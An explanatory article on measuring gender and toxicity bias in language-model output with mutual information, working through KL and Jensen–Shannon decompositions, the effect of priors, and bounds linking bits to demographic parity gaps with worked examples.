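# Mutual information between a protected attribute and text generated by a language model

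## What does it mean for text to carry information about gender or toxicity?

In information theory, mutual information is the average number of bits by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Researchers who study bias in language models use it to measure how much a generated text depends on a protected attribute, a characteristic such as gender, race or religion that should not affect how people are treated. It also works for attributes that no law protects, such as whether a text is toxic (rude, disrespectful or abusive).

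Early evidence of such dependence consisted of examples. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) gave the opening words of a sentence to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released that year. After "The man worked as", the model produced "a car salesman at the local Wal-Mart", and after "The woman worked as", it produced "a prostitute under the name of Hariya". Two sentences are weak evidence, because the model draws its words at random and might have produced either one after either opening. A claim that the text depends on gender is about probabilities, so it requires describing the model in terms of probabilities.

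### A language model as a distribution over texts

Language models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again, until it draws a special end marker or the text reaches a maximum length. The probability of a whole text x is the product of the probabilities along the way:

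p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) · p(end | x₁ … xₙ)

The vertical bar means "given". If "a" follows the prompt with probability 0.6, "nurse" follows that with probability 0.1, and the end marker follows that with probability 0.2, then the complete continuation "a nurse" has probability 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.012.

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over all finite strings. Given a prompt c, it is a conditional distribution, p(x | c). However, *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) gives examples in which the next-token probabilities sum to one at every step but the probabilities of all finite strings sum to less than one. This happens because some of the probability goes to strings that never end, and capping the length prevents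 it.

### Entropy, divergence, distance and information

An invented model that can output only two jobs illustrates the definitions. After "The man worked as a", it outputs "doctor" 75% of the time and "nurse" 25% of the time. After "The woman worked as a", the percentages are reversed. The two prompts are equally likely.

**Entropy** is the uncertainty in a distribution:

H(a) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

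The sum runs over the possible values of a. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits.

**KL divergence** (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the expected log-ratio of one distribution to another, with the average taken under the first:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It also depends on their order. The divergence from the invented model's "man" distribution to an even split between the two jobs is 0.19 bits, but in the other direction it is 0.21 bits. The divergence is infinite if q gives zero probability to something that can happen under p.

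**Total variation distance** is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The total variation distance between the "man" and "woman" distributions is 0.5, since "nurse" has probability 0.25 in one and 0.75 in the other. This distance is symmetric and always lies between 0 and 1.

**Mutual information** compares how often each text and attribute value occur together with how often they would do so if the two were unrelated:

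I(x; a) = Σ p(x, a) log₂ [p(x, a) / (p(x) p(a))] = H(a) − H(a | x)

Here H(a | x) is a reader's average uncertainty about the attribute after seeing the text. In the example, a reader who hasn't seen the text has 1 bit of uncertainty about which gender the prompt named. After seeing "nurse", the reader should assign "woman" a probability of 75%, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. "Doctor" leaves the same amount, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits. People tend to overestimate mutual information, so this looks small for a model that makes "nurse" three times as likely after one prompt as after the other.

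As *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) notes, the first formula is a KL divergence from the joint distribution of text and attribute to the product of their separate distributions. Mutual information is therefore never negative, and it is zero exactly when text and attribute are independent. A correlation coefficient can be zero even when they are dependent, because it detects only linear relationships. For a binary attribute, the first formula also splits into a weighted sum of two simpler divergences, one for each group.

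Mutual information cannot exceed H(a), the entropy of the attribute, which is at most 1 bit for a binary attribute. The entropy of the text is far higher. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) gives a rough estimate of 0.71 bits per byte for its sample of text, or about 71 bits for a sentence of a hundred characters. Even if such a sentence reveals a binary gender attribute completely, at most 1 of those bits is about gender. It therefore makes more sense to compare a measured value with the entropy of the attribute than with the entropy of the text.

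### Three roles for the attribute

I(x; a) does not specify where a comes from. Researchers have used the notation for three different quantities, and a value in bits means something different for each.

*The prompt sets the attribute.* Sheng and colleagues wrote ten sentence openings, five about respect ("XYZ was known for") and five about occupation ("XYZ worked as"), and replaced XYZ with phrases such as "the woman", "the man" and "the Black person". The experimenter fixes the attribute a before any text exists, and so also chooses the prior (the probability of each attribute value before anyone sees the text), usually half and half. Mutual information then measures how well a reader who sees only the continuation could guess which group the prompt named.

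*The output mentions the attribute.* Here the researcher determines a from the finished text instead of setting it in advance. *BOLD* (2021), a collection of prompts for measuring bias, labels a text male if it has more words such as "he", "his" and "boys" than words such as "she", "her" and "girls", and female if it has fewer. Wang, Cheng and Henao (2023), in *Toward Fairness in Text Generation via Mutual Information Minimization*, extend the rule to any set of groups and call the result demographic polarity. A sentence is neutral if it has no group words or if the counts tie, as in a GPT-2 sentence about a clinician's use of "his or her abilities". Most text is neutral. In *BOLD*'s tests with prompts about professions, only 6.57% of texts were labeled male or female.

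When the attribute a is the polarity of the text itself, I(x; a) is close to useless. The text determines its polarity, so H(a | x) is zero and the mutual information equals H(a), which can be misleading as a score. By *BOLD*'s word counts, 127 of GPT-2's texts on science and technology were male and 17 were female, which gives 0.52 bits. Among its texts on health care and medicine, 31 were male and 52 were female, which gives 0.95 bits. The more balanced set gets the higher score, and neither score depends on how the texts describe the men and women in them.

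Researchers who work with polarity therefore replace x with something else. Wang and colleagues use the meaning of the sentence, represented by the numbers the model computes internally at each position. *LIDAO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a property g of the text, such as sentiment, and measures I(g(x); a(x)), where a(x) is the group that the text mentions. This quantity measures whether the model describes one group differently from another, which is much closer to what people mean by bias.

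It has a blind spot, though, which Liu and colleagues themselves point out. If a prompt names a group and asks for a short verdict on it, the reply may be an insult that mentions no group at all. Then a(x) never varies, I(g(x); a(x)) is zero, and the measure registers no bias. Their remedy is to read the group off the prompt and the reply together, as a(c, x). They prove that the mutual information between g(x) and this combined label exceeds I(g(x); a(x)) by at most the conditional entropy H(a(c, x) | a(x)). That entropy is the uncertainty that remains about the true group if we know only which group the reply mentions. It is large exactly when the mentioned group comes from the prompt.

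*The attribute is a label of the output.* Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, treat toxic and non-toxic as the two values of the attribute *a* and use a classifier to get the probability that a text is toxic. They stress that toxicity differs from social bias because each text is toxic or not on its own, while bias is a difference between distributions and can't be established from a single text. For toxicity, low mutual information is therefore a good result only if the rate of toxicity is also low. If the classifier is always certain, the mutual information is 0.47 bits both for a model that is toxic in 10% of its texts and for one that is toxic in 90%, and it is zero for a model that is always toxic.

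Toxicity can also serve as the property g, with a demographic group as the attribute. In *BOLD*, for example, 0.30% of the texts in the African American group were toxic, against 0.19% in the European American group. This comparison concerns unequal treatment, regardless of the total amount of toxic text.

### Local bias, global bias and demographic parity

*Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two levels at which bias can appear when the prompt sets the attribute. Both rely on counterfactual prompts, which are identical except for the group they mention.

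Local bias is a difference between a model's next-token probabilities after two prompts that differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender. For example, a model has local bias if "doctor" is more likely after "he worked as a" than after "she worked as a". Liang and colleagues measure this difference over the whole vocabulary, using KL divergence and Hellinger distance. They still want the model to use relevant context. In "The man performing surgery on a patient is a", the word "surgery" is a good reason to expect "doctor", but "man" is not. Changing only "man" to "woman" isolates the effect of the gendered word.

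Comparing the probability of one phrase after two prompts can be misleading. In *The Missing Minimal Pair*, Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to score "are good at math" after "Boys" and after "Girls". The average log-probability per token was −3.15 for boys and −2.82 for girls, which suggests a bias in favour of girls. But "bad at math" was also more likely for girls, at −2.78 against −3.26 for boys. They found contradictions like this for 17–30% of the stereotypes they tested, across several models and four languages. To avoid them, they treat the two groups as equally likely, allow only the two opposite continuations, and compute the mutual information between group and continuation. With the figures above, the probability of "good" is about 53% for boys and 49% for girls. The mutual information is roughly 0.001 bits, so the association is very weak, and its direction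 is the opposite of what the first comparison suggested.

Global bias is a difference in a property of the whole generated text. Liang and colleagues let the model finish two sentences that differ only in the group they mention, score each with a classifier g, and take the absolute difference between the scores. The result depends heavily on g. Two popular sentiment analysers rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral, so Sheng and colleagues introduced regard, a score for how a text makes its subject look. When people labelled the same texts for both, the sentiment and regard labels had a correlation of 0.95 in sentences about respect but only 0.70 in sentences about occupations.

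Local and global bias are connected because the probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities. Suppose every token of a twenty-token text is 1.1 times as likely after one prompt as after the other. The whole text is then 1.1²⁰, or nearly seven, times as likely. But local bias need not produce global bias. If a model writes "her" after one prompt and "his" after the other, its next-token probabilities are very different, but its texts may be equally flattering.

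Absence of global bias, stated for whole distributions, is an instance of **demographic parity**, also called statistical parity. This is the condition that an outcome is equally likely for every group:

p(g = 1 | a = 0) = p(g = 1 | a = 1)

If g is whether a text is positive and a is the gender of the person it describes, demographic parity requires the same proportion of the model's texts about women and about men to be positive. *INFOFAIR* (Kang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) states that demographic parity holds exactly when I(g; a) = 0. If the outcome is equally likely in every group, its probability within each group equals its overall probability, so p(g, a) = p(g) p(a). Every logarithm in the mutual information sum is then log 1 = 0, so the sum is 0. Conversely, mutual information is the KL divergence between p(g, a) and p(g) p(a), which is zero only when the two are equal. Dividing both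 by p(a) then gives the same outcome probability for every group with p(a) > 0.

The equivalence concerns one outcome g. If the whole text is independent of the group, so that I(x; a) = 0, then every property that anyone could compute from the text satisfies parity as well. It is a far stronger demand. (How much inequality a small but positive value permits is a separate calculation.)

Parity for two attributes taken separately does not guarantee parity for their combination. Kang and colleagues describe a case in which men and women receive job offers at equal rates, as do members of two races, but men of one race and women of the other receive them at a lower rate than everyone else. The offer then has zero mutual information with gender and with race separately, but positive mutual information with the pair (gender, race). Parity for the pair, however, guarantees parity for each attribute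 alone.

### Origins in fair classification

The idea of penalising this quantity predates modern language models and comes from work on classifiers that make decisions about people, such as whom to give credit. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, used a census dataset in which the share of people with high incomes was 19 percentage points greater among men than among women. A standard classifier trained on the data widened the gap to 34 points in its predictions. The gap was still 28 points when gender was removed from the data, because other features were correlated with gender. Kamishima and colleagues therefore defined a "prejudice index", the mutual information between the prediction and the sensitive feature, and added it, with an adjustable weight, to the training loss of a logistic regression. A larger weight makes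 the predictions more independent of the sensitive feature but generally less accurate.

Researchers still compare newer methods against this one. In the experiments in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, it brought the groups' rates of positive predictions very close together, as intended, but left large differences in their error rates, which the penalty does not address. *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) extends it to error rates, to several attributes at once and to outcomes with more than two values. For text, Yang and colleagues minimise I(x; a) while the model is writing, using a word or passage in place of Kamishima and colleagues' yes-or-no prediction.

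## How does the mutual information split into KL divergences?

The definition of mutual information uses p(x, a), the joint distribution of text and attribute. A researcher studying a language model usually has two distributions over texts instead, one for the prompt about a man and one for the prompt about a woman. For a binary attribute, the mutual information is a weighted sum of two KL divergences that involve only these distributions and their average.

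### The derivation

Let α be the prior probability that a = 0, so that a = 1 has probability 1 − α. Someone who doesn't know which prompt the model received will see text x with probability

p(x) = α · p(x | a=0) + (1 − α) · p(x | a=1)

This weighted average of the two groups' distributions is their mixture. The claim is that

I(x; a) = α · KL[p(x | a=0) ‖ p(x)] + (1 − α) · KL[p(x | a=1) ‖ p(x)]

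To prove it, write the joint probability p(x, a) as p(a) p(x | a) in the definition of mutual information. The factor p(a) then cancels inside the logarithm:

I(x; a) = Σₐ Σₓ p(a) p(x | a) log₂ [p(a) p(x | a) / (p(x) p(a))]

= Σₐ p(a) Σₓ p(x | a) log₂ [p(x | a) / p(x)]

The inner sum is, by definition, the KL divergence from one group's distribution to the mixture, and the outer sum weights each divergence by the group's prior. The proof works for any number of groups. Yang and colleagues state the two-group version as a lemma for their method of reducing toxicity and bias, and Stepanova and colleagues use a version for any number of equally weighted groups.

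For example, an invented model can continue "The man worked as a" and "The woman worked as a" with one of only three words. The two prompts are equally likely.

| Next word | After "man" | After "woman" | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| nurse | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| teacher | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

The divergences to the mixture, with the words in the same order, are

KL["man" ‖ mixture] = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.35) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.25) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.4) = 0.257 − 0.132 + 0 = 0.125 bits

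KL["woman" ‖ mixture] = 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.35) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.25) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.4) = −0.161 + 0.271 + 0 = 0.110 bits

The KL divergences average 0.117 bits, which is the mutual information. So a reader who sees the word still has an average of 0.883 bits of uncertainty about the gender in the prompt.

### The same quantity from a classifier

Some terms in these sums are negative, so they are a poor guide to which words reveal the prompt. Bayes' rule gives a better one. It implies that

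p(x | a) / p(x) = p(a | x) / p(a)

The left side compares how likely the text is for one group with how likely it is overall. The right side compares the probability of the group after seeing the text with its probability before. Substituting one for the other gives

I(x; a) = Σₓ p(x) · KL[p(a | x) ‖ p(a)]

Here p(a | x) is the probability that an ideal classifier would assign to each group after reading the text. Each text contributes the KL divergence of p(a | x) from the prior p(a), multiplied by the probability of the text. No contribution can be negative, because a KL divergence never is.

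In the example, "nurse" raises the probability of "woman" from 50% to 80%, and "doctor" lowers it to 29%. "Teacher" leaves it at 50%. The contributions are 0.0695 bits for "nurse", 0.0479 for "doctor" and zero for "teacher", which add up to 0.1174 bits. "Nurse" contributes more than "doctor" although the model produces it less often. Both words' probabilities differ by 30 percentage points between the prompts, but the ratio is 4 for "nurse" and only 2.5 for "doctor".

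The two forms are equal, but the first requires the probability of each text under each group's prompt, while the second requires samples of text and a classifier that predicts the attribute from them. A classifier with two outputs is much easier to build than a distribution over every possible sentence. However, the equality holds only if the classifier gives p(a | x) exactly. A trained classifier approximates it, and its errors carry over into the estimate.

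### Jensen–Shannon divergence and the ceiling of one bit

The weighted sum is called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In 1991, Jianhua Lin defined it for several distributions as the entropy of their mixture minus the weighted average of their entropies. *Nonextensive Generalizations of the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) explains that this difference is also the expected KL divergence from the distributions to their mean. It equals the mutual information between text and group when the weights are the groups' priors. In the example, the mixture has an entropy of 1.559 bits, and the "man" and "woman" distributions have entropies of 1.361 and 1.522 bits, which average 1.441. The difference is again 0.117, allowing for rounding.

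Comparing the groups directly, instead of comparing each with the mixture, would require choosing a direction. In the example, the KL divergence from "man" to "woman" is 0.461 bits, and from "woman" to "man" it is 0.536 bits. The Jensen–Shannon divergence with equal weights is the same in both directions.

It is also always finite. With real models, a direct KL divergence easily becomes infinite, because many programs discard unlikely tokens before drawing the next one. Yang and colleagues drew each token from no more than the 40 most likely candidates in their debiasing experiments. If "nurse" is among the 40 after one prompt but ranks 41st after the other, the direct divergence in one direction is infinite.

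The mixture can't cause this problem, since it contains a share of each group's distribution. For every text, p(x) is at least p(a) p(x | a), so the ratio p(x | a) / p(x) is at most 1 / p(a). It follows that

KL[p(x | a) ‖ p(x)] ≤ log₂ [1 / p(a)]

The divergence is at most log₂(1/α) for the group with prior α and log₂(1/(1 − α)) for the other, so neither can exceed 1 bit when the priors are equal. Weighting these limits by the priors gives α log₂(1/α) + (1 − α) log₂(1/(1 − α)), which is H(a), the same upper bound that the entropy formula gives. The mutual information reaches this bound only if no text can occur for both groups, so that every text reveals which group's prompt produced it.

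### From one token to a whole text

The example stops after one word. For a longer text, the chain rule of mutual information adds up what each token reveals beyond the tokens before it:

I(x; a) = I(x₁; a) + I(x₂; a | x₁) + … + I(xₙ; a | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Each term is again a weighted sum of KL divergences between the groups' next-token distributions and their mixture, but the weights change after each token. If the first token is "doctor", the probability of "man" becomes 71% and that of "woman" 29%. These probabilities replace the original equal weights when we compute how much information the second token adds about the group. The second term is the average of the results over all possible first tokens.

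Suppose the invented model always begins its next sentence with "He" after the prompt about a man and "She" after the prompt about a woman. The job word provides 0.117 bits about gender. The pronoun then identifies the gender with certainty, so it adds the remaining 0.883 bits, for a total of 1 bit. Without the job word, the pronoun would provide the full bit. Adding the two words' separate values would give 1.117 bits, which exceeds the 1-bit maximum for a binary attribute.

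Measuring each word separately can also give values that are too low. A model might write "good cook" or "bad driver" about men and "bad cook" or "good driver" about women, with each phrase equally likely for its group. "Good" is as common for men as for women, and so is "cook", so each word alone carries zero bits about the group, but the whole phrase reveals it. In the chain rule, the first word contributes nothing and the second contributes 1 bit, because the reader already knows the first. A bias test that counts words one at a time would show no difference between the groups.

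No term of the chain rule is negative, so the information the first token carries about the attribute is a lower bound on the information in the whole text. The next-token distributions can therefore differ only slightly right after the prompt and still differ a lot later on.

### Averaging over prompts

Researchers normally use many prompts, so they must choose whether to average before or after computing the mutual information. Let c now stand for the template, the part of the prompt that stays the same when the group changes. Suppose the invented model behaves the opposite way after a second template, where "doctor" has probability 0.2 for men and 0.5 for women, and "nurse" has 0.4 for men and 0.1 for women. If we pool the outputs from both templates, men and women have the same distribution (0.35, 0.25 and 0.40), and the mutual information of the pooled text is zero. But within each template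 it is 0.117 bits, so a reader who knows the template can still learn something about the group from the text.

If the groups have the same priors in every template, the pooled value can be lower than the average over templates, I(x; a | c), but not higher. A theorem in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare shows that, for a fixed prior, mutual information is a convex function of the conditional distributions, so its value for the averaged distributions is at most the average of its values. The average over templates, called the conditional mutual information, is safer for measuring bias because opposite biases in different templates add up in it but can cancel in the pooled value.

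### The prior changes the score

The value of 0.117 bits assumes that the two prompts are equally likely. If 90% of the prompts are about men and 10% about women, the same model scores much lower. The mixture becomes 0.47 for "doctor", 0.13 for "nurse" and 0.40 for "teacher", which is close to the "man" distribution. The divergences are now 0.007 bits for "man" and 0.402 for "woman", so

I(x; a) = 0.9 × 0.007 + 0.1 × 0.402 = 0.046 bits

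The table shows the contribution of each word under both priors.

| Next word | P("woman" given word), 50/50 prior | Bits, 50/50 prior | P("woman" given word), 90/10 prior | Bits, 90/10 prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 29% | 0.0479 | 4% | 0.0155 |
| nurse | 80% | 0.0695 | 31% | 0.0308 |
| teacher | 50% | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| Total | | 0.1174 | | 0.0463 |

Changing the prior doesn't change how the model writes about men or about women. The mutual information falls by about 60% only because the gender in the prompt is less uncertain to begin with. With the skewed prior, a reader should guess "man" even after seeing "nurse". The two divergences also differ greatly, which the low total doesn't show. The divergence of text about women from the mixture is large, but its weight in the sum is only a tenth.

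Dividing the mutual information by the entropy of the attribute removes most of this effect. With a 90/10 prior, the entropy is 0.469 bits and the mutual information is 9.9% of that, compared with 11.7% for equal priors. The correction works less well as the prior becomes more extreme. At 99/1, the mutual information is 0.005 bits, or 6.5% of the entropy.

For fixed conditional distributions, mutual information is a concave function of the prior, as the same theorem in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes states. In the example, it is zero when every prompt is about a woman, rises to a peak of 0.1176 bits when about 52% of prompts are about men, and falls back to zero when every prompt is about a man. Equal priors give almost exactly the same value as the peak.

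For any model, equal priors give at least 94.2% of the highest mutual information that any prior could give. Abbe and Pulikkoonattu (2010) report this result, a theorem by Shulman and Feder, in *Universal A Posteriori Metrics Game*. The theorem is about communication channels in which a sender transmits one of two symbols and a receiver sees a noisy output, but the mathematics is the same if the symbol is the group in the prompt and the output is the text. The worst case is a channel where one symbol always produces the same output and the other sometimes produces a different one. For text, this would be a word that the model sometimes uses for one group and never for the other.

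This makes equal priors a sensible default for comparing models. The score is then close to the most the text could reveal about the group under any prior, and a model can't look better merely because one group is rare in the test set. For a developer who wants to know how much a deployed system's outputs reveal on average, it is reasonable to use the groups' actual shares instead. In either case, a figure in bits is hard to interpret without its prior.

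### Replacing the mixture with another distribution

The mixture is sometimes unavailable or inconvenient, and a researcher may want to compare both groups with some other distribution q, called a reference distribution. This could be the model's output after a neutral prompt such as "The person worked as a". The resulting sum is larger than the mutual information by an exact amount. To see this, multiply and divide by p(x) inside the logarithm:

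log₂ [p(x | a) / q(x)] = log₂ [p(x | a) / p(x)] + log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

Now average both sides over groups and texts. The first term on the right becomes I(x; a). The second doesn't depend on the group, so averaging over the groups turns p(x | a) into p(x), and the term becomes a KL divergence from the mixture to q. The result is

Σₐ p(a) · KL[p(x | a) ‖ q(x)] = I(x; a) + KL[p(x) ‖ q(x)]

*Strongly Convex Divergences* (2020) calls this the compensation identity. Similarly, the mean squared distance from a set of points to any location equals their mean squared distance to their centre plus the squared distance from the centre to that location. The mixture corresponds to the centre.

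With equal priors, four choices of q give these values for the example:

| Reference q | Weighted sum | Mutual information | KL[mixture ‖ q] |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mixture | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0 |
| Uniform over the three words | 0.144 | 0.117 | 0.026 |
| The "woman" distribution | 0.230 | 0.117 | 0.113 |
| The "man" distribution | 0.268 | 0.117 | 0.150 |

(Some rows are off by 0.001 because of rounding.) In the last row, one of the two divergences is zero because it compares the "man" distribution with itself, so the weighted sum is half of the direct divergence from "woman" to "man". A model would produce this row if it continued "The person worked as a" exactly as it continues the sentence about a man. The extra 0.150 bits would come from the model treating "man" as the default. This is a different fault from treating men and women differently, and the identity has a separate term for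 each.

Because a KL divergence is never negative, the weighted sum is an upper bound on the mutual information for any q. A low sum guarantees low mutual information, but a fall in the sum doesn't show that the mutual information has fallen. Replacing the uniform reference with the mixture reduces the sum from 0.144 to 0.117, but the model still favours "doctor" for men and "nurse" for women as much as before. Changing q alone can't reduce the sum below I(x; a), so a method that goes lower has to change the distributions p(x | a).

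In their proof, Yang and colleagues first approximate the true mixture with the model's distribution. They then give the exact version, in which the sum of KL divergences is an upper bound on the mutual information. The two versions agree only if the model's distribution equals the mixture of the two conditional distributions.

The choice of reference matters for small effects too. Stepanova and colleagues point out that a noticeable bias, such as a shift from an even split to 45–55 between two opposite continuations, changes their score by only 0.007 bits. They therefore recommend the score more for comparisons than for judging individual stereotypes. Their formula measures each group's divergence from what they call the "unbiased prior", and it equals the mutual information if that prior is the average over the groups. With a fixed 50–50 prior instead, a model that answered 45–55 for every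 group would score 0.007 bits, although its answers would reveal nothing about the group.

### When the attribute is a label of the text

So far the prompt has set the attribute. If the attribute is instead a fixed label of the text itself, such as toxic or non-toxic, the decomposition still holds, but the two conditional distributions can't overlap because each text has only one label.

Let r be the share of toxic texts. Conditioning on toxicity removes the non-toxic texts and scales up the rest, so each toxic text becomes 1/r times as likely as it is in the model's whole output. The divergence from the toxic distribution to the mixture is therefore log₂(1/r), and for non-toxic texts it is log₂(1/(1 − r)). The sum of the two, weighted by r and 1 − r, is H(a), as for demographic polarity. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) uses the same calculation in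 an unrelated proof in probability theory.

For a model that is toxic 10% of the time, the divergences are 3.322 bits for toxic texts and 0.152 for non-toxic ones:

I(x; a) = 0.1 × 3.322 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.469 bits

A model that is toxic 90% of the time gets the same score because the two divergences swap places, and so do their weights.

This is a more serious problem for training than for measurement. The entropy is highest when half of the texts are toxic. A model that produces toxic text 60% of the time scores 0.971 bits. Reducing the rate to 50% would raise the score to 1 bit, and increasing it to 70% would lower the score to 0.881 bits. An algorithm that took small steps to reduce the mutual information would therefore make this model more toxic.

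In practice, a classifier assigns each text a probability of being toxic, so the measured value is usually below H(a). A lower value isn't necessarily better, because a useless classifier that assigned every text a 10% probability would give a mutual information of zero, however abusive the texts were.

A target for the toxic share gives the score a direction. Let t(a) be the shares that the developer wants, and put them in place of p(a) in the classifier form. The algebra that worked for q gives

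Σₓ p(x) · KL[p(a | x) ‖ t(a)] = I(x; a) + KL[p(a) ‖ t(a)]

The second term penalises a model whose actual shares differ from the target. With a target of 1% toxic text and a classifier that is always right, a model that is toxic 10% of the time scores 0.68 bits, and one that is toxic 90% of the time scores 5.98 bits. For a fixed target below 50%, this score rises linearly with the toxicity rate, so reducing the score always favours less toxic text. Yang and colleagues rely on this asymmetry when they set the prior probability of "toxic" close to zero and keep the priors for gender equal. For toxicity, the prior therefore represents what the developer wants, and the score is no longer the mutual information between the text and its label.

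## How much unequal treatment can a given number of bits allow?

Suppose a language model writes a short text about each job applicant, and an employer's software decides from the text alone whom to interview. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the interview rates of two groups, such as men and women. If we know the mutual information between text and gender, we can calculate the largest gap that any decision rule could produce. A small number of bits allows a larger gap than most people would expect.

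### From bits to the largest possible gap

The total variation distance d between the two groups' text distributions connects the number of bits to the gap in acceptance rates. The probability of any event, including "the software accepts this text", can differ between the groups by at most d. A rule that accepts exactly the texts that are more likely for one group produces a gap of d. In the example with three job words, accepting only "doctor" selects 50% of men and 20% of women, so d = 0.3. If a classifier rates texts between 0 and 1, the groups' average scores can also differ by at most d, which limits global bias measured in that way.

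The distance also determines how accurately a reader can guess the group from the text. If the two groups are equally common, the best strategy is to guess the group for which the text is more likely, which is right (1 + d)/2 of the time. In the example, this means guessing "man" after "doctor", "woman" after "nurse" and either one after "teacher", which is right 65% of the time.

To relate d to bits, let u be the difference between the probabilities that an ideal classifier gives to the two groups after reading a text. For "nurse", these are 80% and 20%, so u = 0.6. For "doctor" u is 0.43, and for "teacher" it is zero. With equal priors, the average of u over all texts is d:

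0.25 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.43 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.3

Each text also contributes information, and the amount depends only on u:

k(u) = 1 − h((1 − u)/2), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

So d is the average of u, and the mutual information is the average of k(u). The function k is convex and rises from 0 at u = 0 to 1 at u = 1. It therefore never exceeds u, which gives I ≤ d. The average of a convex function is also at least the function of the average, which gives I ≥ k(d). Together,

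1 − h((1 − d)/2) ≤ I(x; a) ≤ d

In the example, the bounds give 0.066 ≤ 0.117 ≤ 0.3. *The Differential Entropy of Mixtures* (2018) credits the upper bound to Lin. *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) and *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures* (2014) independently derived the lower bound.

Neither bound can be improved without knowing more about the model. A model that always writes one of two words, and favours one for men as strongly as the other for women, meets the lower bound, because every text is equally revealing. A model meets the upper bound if some of its texts reveal the gender completely, say with "he" or "she", and the rest reveal nothing. (*Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) states that this happens only if the two distributions are identical or don't overlap, but the pronoun model is a counterexample.) If we know only that a model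 scores 0.117 bits, the gap for the most unequal rule must be between 12 and 40 percentage points, and in the example it is 30.

The table gives these limits for two equally likely groups.

| Mutual information (bits) | Gap of the most unequal rule, at least (points) | Gap of the most unequal rule, at most (points) | Best guesser is right, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 50.6% |
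| 0.001 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 51.9% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 11.8 | 55.9% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 26.2 | 63.1% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 36.8 | 68.4% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 51.4 | 75.7% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 78.0 | 89.0% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100% |

A score of 0.01 bits is only 1% of the maximum for a binary attribute, but it allows a gap of nearly 12 percentage points, for example if the software interviews 44% of one group and 56% of the other. The gap can be this large because information grows with the square of the gap when the gap is small. A simpler bound in *Lectures on Entropy*, converted to bits, is I ≥ d²/(2 ln 2), or d ≤ 1.18 √I. Halving the largest gap this bound allows therefore requires cutting the information to a quarter, and guaranteeing a gap below one percentage point requires keeping the information below about 0.00007 bits.

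### A limit for every classifier

Researchers first proved guarantees of this kind for representations, the lists of numbers that an encoder produces from data about people. Other people then build classifiers on these representations, and the owner of the data can't know which classifiers they will build. A common precaution is to train a second network, called an adversary, to predict the protected attribute from the representation, and to adjust the encoder until the adversary fails. But a stronger adversary may later be able to predict the attribute.

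Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, proved a limit that doesn't depend on an adversary. For any decision rule that uses only the representation z,

I(z; a) ≥ g(π, Δ)

where π is the prior of one group, Δ is the rule's parity gap, and g is zero at Δ = 0 and strictly increasing. A ceiling on the information is therefore a ceiling on the gap of every classifier. In their experiments on census data, the estimated information always exceeded g, and the gap shrank as the information fell.

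Earlier work often justified minimising the information with the data processing inequality, which states that processing can't add information. If ŷ is a decision made from z, then I(ŷ; a) ≤ I(z; a), so a decision based on a 0.01-bit text carries at most 0.01 bits about gender. Gupta and colleagues point out that this alone gives no limit on the gap. Both sides of the inequality are in bits, so limiting the gap also requires a minimum for the information that a decision with a given gap must carry. With equal priors the minimum is k(Δ), so k(Δ) ≤ I(ŷ; a) ≤ I(z; a), which gives the limits in the table.

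Gupta and colleagues' proof starts from the weighted sum of two KL divergences and replaces each with a lower bound that depends on the distance between distributions. Their constants are looser than necessary because they add up |p − q| and use the whole sum as the limit on Δ, although Δ can't exceed half of it. For 0.01 bits and equal priors, their function allows a gap of 23.5 percentage points instead of 11.8.

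With the factor restored, the same argument gives a simple formula for two groups with priors α and 1 − α:

I(x; a) ≥ 2α(1 − α)d² / ln 2

The guarantee weakens as one group becomes rarer. With a 90/10 split, 0.01 bits guarantees only that the gap is below 20 points.

For more than two groups, Gupta and colleagues multiply the gap by the share of the smallest group, which makes the bound very weak. If that share is 2%, their formula can't rule out a gap of 100 points unless the information is below 0.0003 bits. Looking only at the two groups being compared gives a stronger bound. By the chain rule, the total information is at least the pair's combined share of the population times the information between group and text within the pair. If each group has 2% of the population, a gap of 100 points requires at least 0.04 bits. With a total of 0.01 bits, the gap between them could still be 57 points,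 so an audit with many small groups should compare them in pairs.

### From representations to generated text

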